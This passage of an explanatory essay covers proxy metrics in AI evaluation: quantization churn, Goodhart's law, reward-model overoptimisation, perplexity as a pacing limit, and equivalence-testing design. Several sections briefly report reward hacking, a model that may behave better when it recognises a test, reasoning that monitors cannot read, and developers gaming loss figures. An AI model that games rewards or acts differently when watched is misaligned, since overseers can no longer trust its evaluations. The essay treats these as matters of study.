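In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) looked for the same cancellation in tests of social bias. They compared ten models with five quantized versions of each on 13 sets of questions. In one set, BBQ, the questions don't contain enough information to decide between two people, so the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. Another, FMT10K, uses conversations of several turns designed to draw a biased reply from the model.

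The first test was whether each average bias score had changed significantly. After a correction for the large number of tests, 11.4% of the scores had, some towards more bias and some towards less. Where the average had not changed significantly, 13% to 14% of answers still flipped between biased and unbiased in BBQ and one other multiple-choice set, and 21% did in FMT10K. The 21% figure may be too high, because a language model classified the replies, and in a check on other conversational and writing tasks its classifications often showed changes in bias that were not there. A non-significant result also does not prove that the average stayed the same, which would take a separate test of equivalence.

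Averages over all social groups can hide opposite changes for different groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while biased answers about men rose by 7%. The largest changes in the study, a fall of 14.1% for short people and a rise of 18.6% for men, came from two different models. Across all models, the changes were only −1.1% for short people and +1.6% for men.

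The number of bits per weight affected bias scores much more than model size did. With 8-bit weights, about 2% of the average bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models.

### Rare words that a model writes but cannot define

Even without gains to offset it, a loss may barely change an average if it affects only a small part of what the model knows. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 small and medium-sized models on 429 rare English words. They asked each model to write sentences containing each word and, separately, to define it. They repeated this with increasingly compressed versions of the models, down to about 2.6 bits per weight.

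At full precision, the small model Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. The most compressed version did not recognise the word and suggested it might be a misspelling of "dire". When asked to use "dirge", it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

The table compares this model with a larger one whose perplexity rose by almost the same amount.

| Model | Rise in perplexity | Sentences containing the word | Correct definitions |
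|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 47.6% | 91% → 89% | 84% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 95% → 91% | 90% → 87% |

Perplexity changed in both models, but it did not distinguish the one that had lost nearly half its correct definitions from the one that had lost almost none. It was more useful for detecting complete failure. The most compressed version of Qwen2.5-3B produced only strings of digits and fragments of text, and its perplexity rose from 9 to 21,797.

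The sentence test is much easier than the definition test because the prompt contains the word and the model only has to copy it. Singh and colleagues did not score whether the sentences used the word correctly, so they also compared definitions of rare words with definitions of 100 common ones. In all eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, compression damaged the definitions of rare words more, and the difference was significant in six.

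Compression does not always harm rare knowledge more than common knowledge. Singh and colleagues cite a study of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters in which compression reduced accuracy more on questions about well-known people and things than on questions about obscure ones. Their own results apply mainly to small models under heavy compression. The standard 4-bit format they tested caused no significant loss of definitions in any model with at least 1 billion parameters.

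### Flips compared with ordinary noise

A developer could object that flips are just noise. The same model can give different answers when the server restarts or processes requests in different groups, because the order of the arithmetic changes and tiny rounding differences can change the answer when two options score almost equally. Compression might only be changing more of these close answers.

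Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these effects separately. Each time, they gave the same 2,400 questions from 12 public tests to two models that Cloudflare released for choosing among fixed options, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion). They counted every change in the chosen option, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

| What changed | Clef-flash: changed answers | Clef: changed answers |
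|---|---|---|
| Server restarted | 0–20 | 0–22 |
| Different software for running the model | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Questions processed eight at a time instead of singly | 8 | 15 |
| Different code for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit quantization | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| 4-bit quantization | 139 | 84–136 |

4-bit quantization changed 3.5% to 5.8% of answers, about four to seven times as many as the largest source of noise, which changed 0.92%. The result for 8-bit quantization is less clear because its smallest effects, 21 and 25 changed answers, are barely above those of the noisiest restarts. But those restarts were of a 4-bit model on different software. Restarting the 16-bit originals on the software that ran these two 8-bit models changed no answers.

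Most of the changes from quantization also persist between runs. In three separate runs, one 4-bit version of Clef differed from the original on 137, 139 and 137 questions. No two of these runs differed on more than 22 questions, so the second run repeated at least 115 of the first run's 137 changed answers, and so did the third.

On the full set of 31,275 questions, another 4-bit version of Clef changed 1,000 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right, and 134 went from one wrong answer to another. The total number of correct answers therefore fell by six, or 0.02 percentage points. Changing only the software that ran the model changed about 156 answers.

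The objection is right that flips happen mostly where the original model was unsure. The original Clef-flash gave its first choice a probability below 0.7 on 16% of questions, and these questions accounted for 86% to 90% of the flips under 4-bit quantization. Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in their bias tests, where 10% to 20% of the most uncertain answers changed but usually fewer than 2% of the confident ones. This fits the bound on changed decisions, in which a small error can flip an answer only if the input is already close to the boundary. Losing such an answer may matter little on average, because the original was unsure of it. However, a user who asks one of the 436 questions now gets a wrong answer instead of a right one, and will probably get it again each time they ask.

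These noise levels were measured on one family of models and one type of machine, in tests where the model only picks an option. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite another study in which changing the software alone moved test scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. The measured noise levels therefore can't show how much of the churn in the 1,707 public comparisons was noise.

A second check, in *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026), used a much smaller model with 421 million parameters. Rerunning the model with different batch sizes and question orders changed none of its 2,294 answers. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its answers to questions like those in its training data, and 21.4% of its answers to questions from public tests of a kind it had not trained on. The model did little better than guessing on the unfamiliar questions, so losing many of those answers mattered little.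 But a developer who measured changes only on familiar questions would still underestimate the rate on unfamiliar ones by a factor of about five.

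## How far the gap extends to AI evaluation in general

Test accuracy, which barely moved while a thousand of a compressed model's answers changed, is not a reconstruction error. Nobody rebuilds anything when a language model takes a mathematics test. A similar gap can still open if three things are true:

- The evaluator computes the score on something other than the target property.
- Developers select or train systems by that score.
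- A system can improve the score in ways that leave the target unchanged or make it worse.

A mismatch between a score and its target does limited harm until people act on the score. When developers keep the systems that score best, they also keep any traits that raise the score without improving performance on the target.

### What a benchmark measures

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness but didn't clearly define them, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A benchmark without a clear definition may still measure something useful, but readers can't check whether it measures the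 intended ability.

The scoring rule can affect a model's score as much as the questions do. When a model answers a mathematics problem in several lines of text, a program has to find the final number before comparing it with the correct one. A strict rule might accept only a number that follows the words "The answer is", while a loose rule might take the last number in the text. A correct response that ends "so she has 18 eggs left" would fail under the strict rule and pass under the loose one.

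Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's responses to GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and the reported accuracy on the same responses moved from 0.232 to 0.566. The change of rule therefore altered the marking of at least a third of the questions, a larger effect than any Singh found from compression. This exploratory result comes from one model on one test, so it doesn't show how sensitive other benchmarks are. The higher score isn't necessarily the true one either. In the example, the strict rule also tests whether a model follows a format, and the loose rule can give credit for a number that happens to come last.

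Vocabulary also affects scores. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compares the words in benchmarks with the words in training data, using a cross-entropy that ignores word order:

$$H=-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 q(w)$$

Here *p*(*w*) is the share of a benchmark's words that are *w*, and *q*(*w*) is the share in the training data. Each use of a word that makes up one in 1,000 training words adds about 10 bits to a total that is then averaged over the benchmark's words, while a word that makes up one in 100,000 adds 16.6. Models did better on benchmarks where this average was lower. Single-word frequencies don't measure reasoning, so some of what passes for reasoning may be familiarity. However, models trained on data that share a benchmark's vocabulary probably also learn its subject, which would be a real gain in ability.

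### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. Goodhart's law now usually refers to any measure that becomes unreliable when somebody makes it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

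In the regressional variant, selecting the highest score also selects for good luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and tests each on 200 questions. Chance typically moves a score by about 3.2 percentage points. If these chance errors are independent across versions, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 76% on average, even though all the versions are equally good.

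In the extremal variant, a relation holds over the usual range but fails at the end of it. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1, and over that range a higher score was a reasonable sign of more knowledge. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the newsletter Understanding AI concludes that a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Beyond that point, a model that has memorised the answer key, including its errors, will outscore one that answers correctly.

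The causal variant arises when the score and the target usually rise together, but raising the score directly does not improve the target. For example, more capable models may also be better at following answer formats. Training a model to write "The answer is" before its result would raise its score under the strict extraction rule without teaching it any mathematics.

In the adversarial variant, someone whose aims differ from the evaluator's learns what the evaluator measures and manipulates the result. For example, a company facing a limit on how capable its models may be has a reason to make them look weaker.

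### Training against a model of human preference

Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so the score is the goal of this training as well as a way to choose between finished systems.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to plot systematically what happens when this training goes too far, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept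 rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

They fitted the gold score with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The coefficients α and β describe the initial benefit and how quickly it fades. For best-of-*n* sampling, *d*² is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives:

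| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

So choosing from 10,000 answers would give a slightly worse result than choosing from ten, even though the small reward model would score the winner much higher. In the experiments, larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. Because the gold standard was also a network, the curves don't show when people would have started to dislike the answers.

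Developers can also update the reward model by collecting new preferences on the improved chatbot's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated several rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, but so did the gains in quality. Starting each round from the original language model was reliable, while models started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The gap between reward and preference therefore depends partly on how developers run the training.

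Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. This could help developers find out why an unwanted behaviour spreads, which they can't tell from the total reward.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

Perplexity, a measure closely related to reconstruction loss, is the subject of a current policy debate. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity figures and proposed that developers use the measure to inform shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training a language model as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. If a model gives the next word a probability *p*, an ideal code can store that word in −log₂ *p* bits, so better prediction means a shorter file.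 The decoder recovers the text exactly, and perplexity depends only on the length of the code.

Under the proposal, developers would commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached an agreed milestone. Eight days later, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also wanted agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

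*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report, summarises Pachocki's reasons for measuring perplexity. Perplexity covers a wide range of abilities in one number and does not saturate as easily as a benchmark. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists log perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely next tokens, and the mathematical model's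 to a choice among 2.1.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges in the post: perplexity values are hard to compare across companies, they are detached from evaluations that anyone can act on, they leave out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Comparison is hard partly because models divide text into tokens differently, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Mowshowitz still considers the measure highly useful.

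A model's loss on a multiple-choice question can fall even as its answer changes from right to wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and no other option more than 0.25, so it answers correctly. A later version gives the correct option 0.40 but a wrong one 0.45, so it answers incorrectly, even though its loss on the correct option has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92.

### Kaplan's reply

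Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with figures from his company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One is that it doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

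| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a low loss usually means a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a higher loss doesn't mean its ability is limited. For example, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

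The capability score is also a proxy. Reinforcement learning often uses tasks with checkable answers, much like those in benchmarks, so it may raise the score more than it raises ability on other tasks. But the differences here are large, and a limit that didn't account for them would miss a major source of progress.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make the loss look worse. They usually want to lower it, but a limit would give them a reason to raise it. As a crude example, a model could put 10% of its probability on a meaningless token at every step. If the unit is nats per token, this would raise the log-perplexity by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which is more than three times the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) and a newer unreleased OpenAI model (0.732). The model would lose no ability, because the developer could block the meaningless token when generating text.

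An auditor would probably catch this trick. Kaplan gives less obvious examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or letting the format of the evaluation data drift from that of the training data. He also argues that a worse loss costs a company almost nothing because customers don't pay for low loss. To look weaker on capability tests, a company would have to release a worse product or lie about the results. Larsen and colleagues agree that developers could game perplexity, but think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is at least a concrete number.

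Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flawed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue the score. As evidence, he compares four models that went through post-training together. An automated audit gave them misalignment scores of 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest, where lower is better. He calls this evidence preliminary because the largest model, Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

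OpenAI has the opposite worry. Models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Neither argument shows which kind of training is riskier at a given level of capability.

The two proposals overlap despite the dispute over loss. Pachocki asked for other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues support perplexity limits as one part of such a system, though they prefer other proposals to a simple perplexity cap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also tracks how well people oversee AI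 agents and how the company allocates computing power. These are useful proxies too, but none of them measures how dangerous a model is.

### What changes without an original

A reconstruction can be compared directly with its original. Kriesel could lay a scan beside the paper and see that a digit had changed, whatever the compression software's error score was. And if the reconstruction error is exactly zero, the copy will serve every task that the original would, so the proxy (low error) and the target (preserved meaning) match at that point, even if they don't at ordinary error levels.

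Most AI evaluations have neither advantage. A perfect benchmark score covers only the questions on the benchmark, and a perfect score on MMLU would suggest that the model had memorised the answer key. Evaluators also have no original to compare a model's output with when they judge whether an answer is helpful or a decision is safe. They use substitutes such as expert opinions, answer keys and reward models, any of which may be wrong, so when a substitute conflicts with the score, they can't assume that the score is wrong.

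A language model may recognise a test and behave differently, a possibility that Anthropic's explanations of Claude's activations also raised. This adds a source of error that ordinary compression doesn't have, since a scanner works the same way whether or not anyone checks the page.

Perplexity falls in between because every prediction can be checked against an exact reference, the next word of the text, but the capability that Pachocki and Kaplan want to limit has no such reference.

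### A proxy that has held up

Pretraining loss has been a good guide to progress among Anthropic's recent models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. 机器之心 reports the loss and capability score of these seven models, all from 2026:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
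| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher capability score. Some of this agreement may come from better reinforcement learning over the same months, since any two things that improve with time will appear related. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. A given drop in loss also doesn't always bring the same gain in capability. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before, without a comparable acceleration in the capability index.

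The measure works better for tracking progress than for enforcing a limit. Progress is shown by a lower loss, which is hard to achieve on text that is really new to a model unless the model learns more about how such text works. A limit instead rewards developers for raising the loss, and they can easily do that without making the model forget anything.

Agreement between measures built in different ways can provide further support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before models usually fail at it, showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both measures show that progress sped up that year, but their estimates of the acceleration differ by a factor of about two.

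## How to design an evaluation that catches the gap

An evaluator who still has the originals can check a system in seven steps. The early steps take little effort and can rule out a bad system before anyone starts the later ones.

| Step | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the task and the change that matters | A score with no connection to the task | Time of someone who knows the task |
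| 2. Compare the fidelity score with trivial copies | A good score that a useless copy also gets | A few minutes of computing |
| 3. Score the task on originals and copies, item by item | Gains and losses that cancel | A second test run |
| 4. Test minimal pairs | Loss of one small, deciding detail | Making the pairs by hand |
| 5. Use an independent evaluator | Private codes, or a classifier fitted to the system | A second model or human readers |
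| 6. Report rare and high-stakes groups separately | Damage hidden by the overall average | Collecting enough rare cases |
| 7. Search for worst cases | Failures that ordinary test data rarely contain | Computing time and expertise |

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

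### Name the change and the acceptable loss

A usable definition of preserved meaning specifies a question that must have the same answer for the original and the copy. For a scanned building plan, the question could be "What area does the plan give for each room?", and any changed digit would be a failure. An evaluator can't count failures with a definition like "The copy should look the same."

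The evaluator also has to set a margin, which is the largest acceptable loss. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting it before seeing the data and basing it on a practical requirement, such as a service agreement, instead of picking a round number. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) compare two ways to train an image model. They chose a margin of 0.01 in AUC because a smaller improvement would not justify the more complicated method, but they present this as an illustration because they set the margin only when they analysed the results.

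Sometimes an evaluation only needs to rule out worse results. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) distinguishes equivalence from non-inferiority. Equivalence means that a new treatment is neither better nor worse than the old one by more than the margin, while non-inferiority means only that it is not worse by more than the margin. A developer who would welcome better results from the copies needs to show only non-inferiority.

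### Test the copies and the test itself

Trivial copies include a uniform grey picture, a heavily blurred one or the previous frame of a video. If one of them scores nearly as well as the system, the fidelity score can't support a claim about the task. For tools that explain a model, the equivalent comparison is a partly random version of the tool, such as the frozen sparse autoencoders.

To measure task performance, the evaluator runs the same test on the originals and the copies and stores every result. Running the originals twice shows how many results change without compression. The tests of the originals and the copies have to use the same items, which is not always the case in public records. Singh excluded 36 comparisons because the leaderboard had tested the original and compressed models on entirely different items.

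An insensitive test can make a bad copy look as good as the original. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm gives the same result on both. The European Medicines Agency uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to detect a real difference, and warns that a trial without it can falsely suggest equivalence. Drug researchers can check for assay sensitivity by including a placebo group. Similarly, an evaluator of copies can include some deliberately damaged ones and check that they score lower.

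Minimal pairs make the test more sensitive to a particular detail. The two items in a pair differ only in that detail, such as a 6 in place of an 8, and the system passes only if the receiver answers correctly for both. A receiver that always gives the same answer gets half the items right but passes none of the pairs.

A comparison within pairs can still mislead. Lek and colleagues, who used pairs to test descriptions of activations, also measured how well the judge answered without any description. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 with no description, 0.6 with the right description and 0.2 with the description for the other text. The correct answer is three times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one, but mostly because the wrong description misleads the judge.

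### Check the evaluator

An independent evaluator should first label items with known answers, because when changes in meaning are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false reports than true ones. Suppose copying alters the meaning of 1% of items, and the evaluator detects 90% of these changes but also reports a change in 3% of the unaltered items. It will report changes in about 3.9% of all items, and more than three quarters of those reports will be false. People can recheck the reported changes, but they also need to check a random sample of the other items to estimate how many changes the evaluator missed.

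Lek and colleagues required their judge to quote the source whenever it called a claim supported or contradicted. This makes its decisions easier to check, though a judge can still misread the passage it quotes.

An independent evaluator can also go out of date when the system changes. Dingeto fitted probes to a model that was still training, and within 1,500 more steps they did little better than guessing. A simple realignment of the activations restored the probes' accuracy, which showed that the information was still there. Someone who relied on the old probes without realignment would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost it.

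### Rare groups and worst cases

A group needs enough items of its own before a clean result means much. If a system makes no errors on *n* independent items, the highest error rate *q* that the data leave plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-q)^n=0.05$$

If a test finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* for large *n*. Thirty perfect copies of a rare kind of lesion are compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5%, and 300 perfect copies with a rate of up to 1%.

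Finding worst cases takes a deliberate search, like the one for the small features that the knee scan network reproduced worst. The evaluator should report how many attempts the search made and what changes it allowed, since a search that finds nothing may just have been too short. Worst cases also need a separate limit. Nobody knows how often an attacker will use them, so an average that included them would have no clear meaning.

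### Show that a difference is small enough

Finding no significant difference between two systems does not show that they are equivalent. The study may have been too small to detect a difference, as *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains. Suppose an evaluator tests 50 items, and copying turns four correct answers wrong and two wrong answers correct. The net loss of 4 percentage points is far from significant, but a true loss of 12 points would also fit the data.

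Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and tests whether the data rule this out. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), each with a 5% risk of error. One test must rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other a gain of that size. Knopov and Shvai show that both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The European Medicines Agency asks for a 95% interval, which is stricter.

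For example, 4-bit compression turned 436 of the model Clef's 31,275 answers from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. If the questions are independent, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −0.17 to +0.14 points. Clef would therefore pass the test at a margin of 0.2 points, even though 866 answers switched. The test only supports a claim about average accuracy, so the evaluation still has to report the number of switched answers alongside the result.

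An evaluator can also report the smallest margin at which the test would succeed, here about 0.17 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports its result this way because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. The reader then has to decide whether the margin is small enough.

### How many items the test needs

The number of items needed depends mainly on the margin *m* and the churn *p*. Each item contributes −1 if copying made its answer wrong, +1 if copying corrected it, and 0 otherwise. If the true difference is zero, these values have variance *p*, and their average over *n* items has standard error √(*p*/*n*).

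The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed difference. To fit inside the margin, the observed difference must therefore stay at least 1.645 standard errors away from the edge. Allowing another 0.842 standard errors for chance gives

$$m=(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}},\qquad n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt p}{m}\right)^2$$

With 12% churn and a margin of 2 points, the evaluation needs (2.487 × 0.346 / 0.02)², or about 1,855 items. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to about 7,420.

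Singh, who published these figures, says they give an 80% chance of certifying two truly equal models. This is true for a one-sided test. In a two-sided test, random variation has a 20% chance of pushing the difference over each edge, so the chance of certifying the models is only 60%. Lakens uses 1.282 instead of 0.842, as do Knopov and Shvai, which reduces the risk at each edge to 10%.

| Claim, with an 80% chance of success | Items for a 2-point margin | Items for a 1-point margin |
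|---|---|---|
| Not worse by more than the margin | 1,855 | 7,420 |
| Neither better nor worse by more than the margin | 2,570 | 10,277 |

These numbers are for a true difference of zero. If the copies lower accuracy by 1 point, showing that they lower it by less than 2 takes about 7,420 items, even in a one-sided test. Testing the two systems on different items would require about four times as many items on average, by Singh's estimate.

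A harder benchmark can need fewer items. By the same one-sided calculation, Singh's typical requirement for a 2-point margin is 2,164 questions on MMLU but 749 on GPQA, a more difficult science test, because compression changed fewer results on GPQA. For a graded score, the evaluator first has to measure the variance of the change in score, then use it in place of *p*.

Adding more evaluation items is not enough if the claim concerns a training method, because another training run could produce a different system. Knopov and Shvai compared their two methods with two runs each. Given the variation between runs, they had only about a 3% chance of showing that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01, even if the methods were identical. They would have needed about 12 runs per method for an 80% chance.

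### What published claims leave out

In August 2026, Singh proposed five requirements for any claim that a compressed model matches its original:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the churn beside the net change.
4. Compare the number of items tested with the number required.
5. Release the result for every item.

Singh based the list partly on an audit of 17 published claims from research papers, model descriptions and software vendors. One turned out not to meet the inclusion rules. None of the other 16 had a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six cited a measured result instead. None of the 16 came with item-by-item results for the tasks in the claim, although three came with them for other tasks.

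Ten of the 16 claims were based on evaluations with enough items for a 2-point margin, assuming typical churn for similar models. Another, in the GPTQ paper, was based on 1,838 items, but Singh's calculation required 2,010. The other five lacked the information or the kind of score that the calculation needs. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and the sample is too small to estimate how common these omissions are in the field.

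The public test records were less conclusive. Among the 1,398 comparisons of older community models, 4.9% could be certified within 2 points and 26.5% showed a significant difference, but 69.2% met neither criterion. (Eight comparisons met both, which can happen when a real difference is smaller than the margin.) Among the 309 newer comparisons, 77.7% met neither. So in most cases the test could not establish whether compression had made a relevant difference.

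Releasing every result is probably the most useful requirement, because other people can then compute the churn and run the test at their own margin. It is also easy, since the file for a few thousand questions is only a few megabytes. However, a developer could meet all five requirements with a benchmark unrelated to the user's task. The requirements also don't include minimal pairs, an independent evaluator or a search for worst cases.

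### A plan for cameras that look for intruders

Suppose a company wants to send pictures from fixed cameras over a learned link to a control centre, where a detector raises an alarm if a person appears. The numbers in this plan are made up to show how the steps fit together.

The change that matters is a missed intruder, where the detector raises an alarm on the original video of a person but not on the rebuilt one. The company accepts at most one additional miss per 100 intruders. It would welcome fewer misses, so a one-sided test is enough.

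The evaluation should have a separate limit on false alarms. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), a test specification for detecting emergencies in camera images, uses a weighted detection cost. This is useful for ranking systems, but it can hide a trade-off between misses and false alarms. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the cost stays the same when the miss rate rises by 1 point and the false-alarm rate falls by 10.

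The trivial copy is a picture of the same scene with nobody in it. A distant person might cover 360 of the 307,200 pixels in a frame and differ from the background by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If nothing else has changed, the empty picture has a PSNR of almost 40 dB. A link that sent only this picture would score very well on PSNR but miss every intruder.

In a pilot test, the link changes the detector's result for 4% of people who walk past. With a 1-point margin, the one-sided formula gives a sample size of 2,474 walks. Staff would need about 82 hours to record them at two minutes each, but they could reuse the recordings for later versions of the link. Each walk counts as one item, however many frames it contains, because errors in neighbouring frames are not independent.

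The minimal pairs show the same view just before and just after a person enters it, including people who are far away, partly hidden or wearing dark clothes. A few security guards and a second detector trained only on ordinary camera pictures also judge a sample of the rebuilt videos. They judge the originals too, on a different day, so that their usual errors don't count against the link. Some videos pass through the link at a signal strength known to ruin them. If the miss rate doesn't rise on those videos, the test is too insensitive to use.

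To test the worst cases, engineers disturb the radio signal and the scene in front of the camera, separately and together. They record the weakest disturbance that hides a person while the picture still passes the control centre's quality checks.

Suppose the ordinary test gives these results:

| Conditions | Walks | Newly missed | Newly detected | Change in miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at night | 300 | 30 | 4 | +8.7 points |
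| All others | 2,174 | 22 | 43 | −1.0 points |
| Total | 2,474 | 52 | 47 | +0.2 points |

The upper end of the 90% interval for the total is an increase of about 0.9 points, so the link passes the overall test. But on rainy nights it hides far more intruders than the company accepts, and an intruder can choose to come on such a night. The company should reject this version or keep the old link for rainy nights.

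### What the task score still misses

The company wants to prevent break-ins, and the rate of detected walkers is only a proxy for that. Real intruders may crawl or hide in ways the staff did not think to record, and guards may ignore an alarm. Testing several outcomes helps, and Bazzani and Mossing recommend a wide range of evaluations because their scores moved in different directions during training. A relevant measure may still be too noisy for choosing between systems. When comparing variants, Bazzani and Mossing left out their test for fabricated information because its results differed too much between training runs.

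Designers can only test for tasks they have thought of. If the company later wants to read number plates, its intruder test will not show whether the link preserves them. Keeping a random sample of the original videos would let the company check this without recording everything again, but it still could not recover number plates from the rebuilt videos if the link had discarded them.

### Train on the task or keep the test separate

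Once developers have a better measure, they can add it to the training loss. This can recover information that training on reconstruction alone would lose. Doing so recovered most of the small features that the knee scan network had lost.

The system may also learn to satisfy the new term without doing the task. For example, long training with a factuality reward made NLA descriptions vague. Dingeto rewarded descriptions for claims that the reconstruction depended on, and the reward rose, but the descriptions did not improve in a separate audit.

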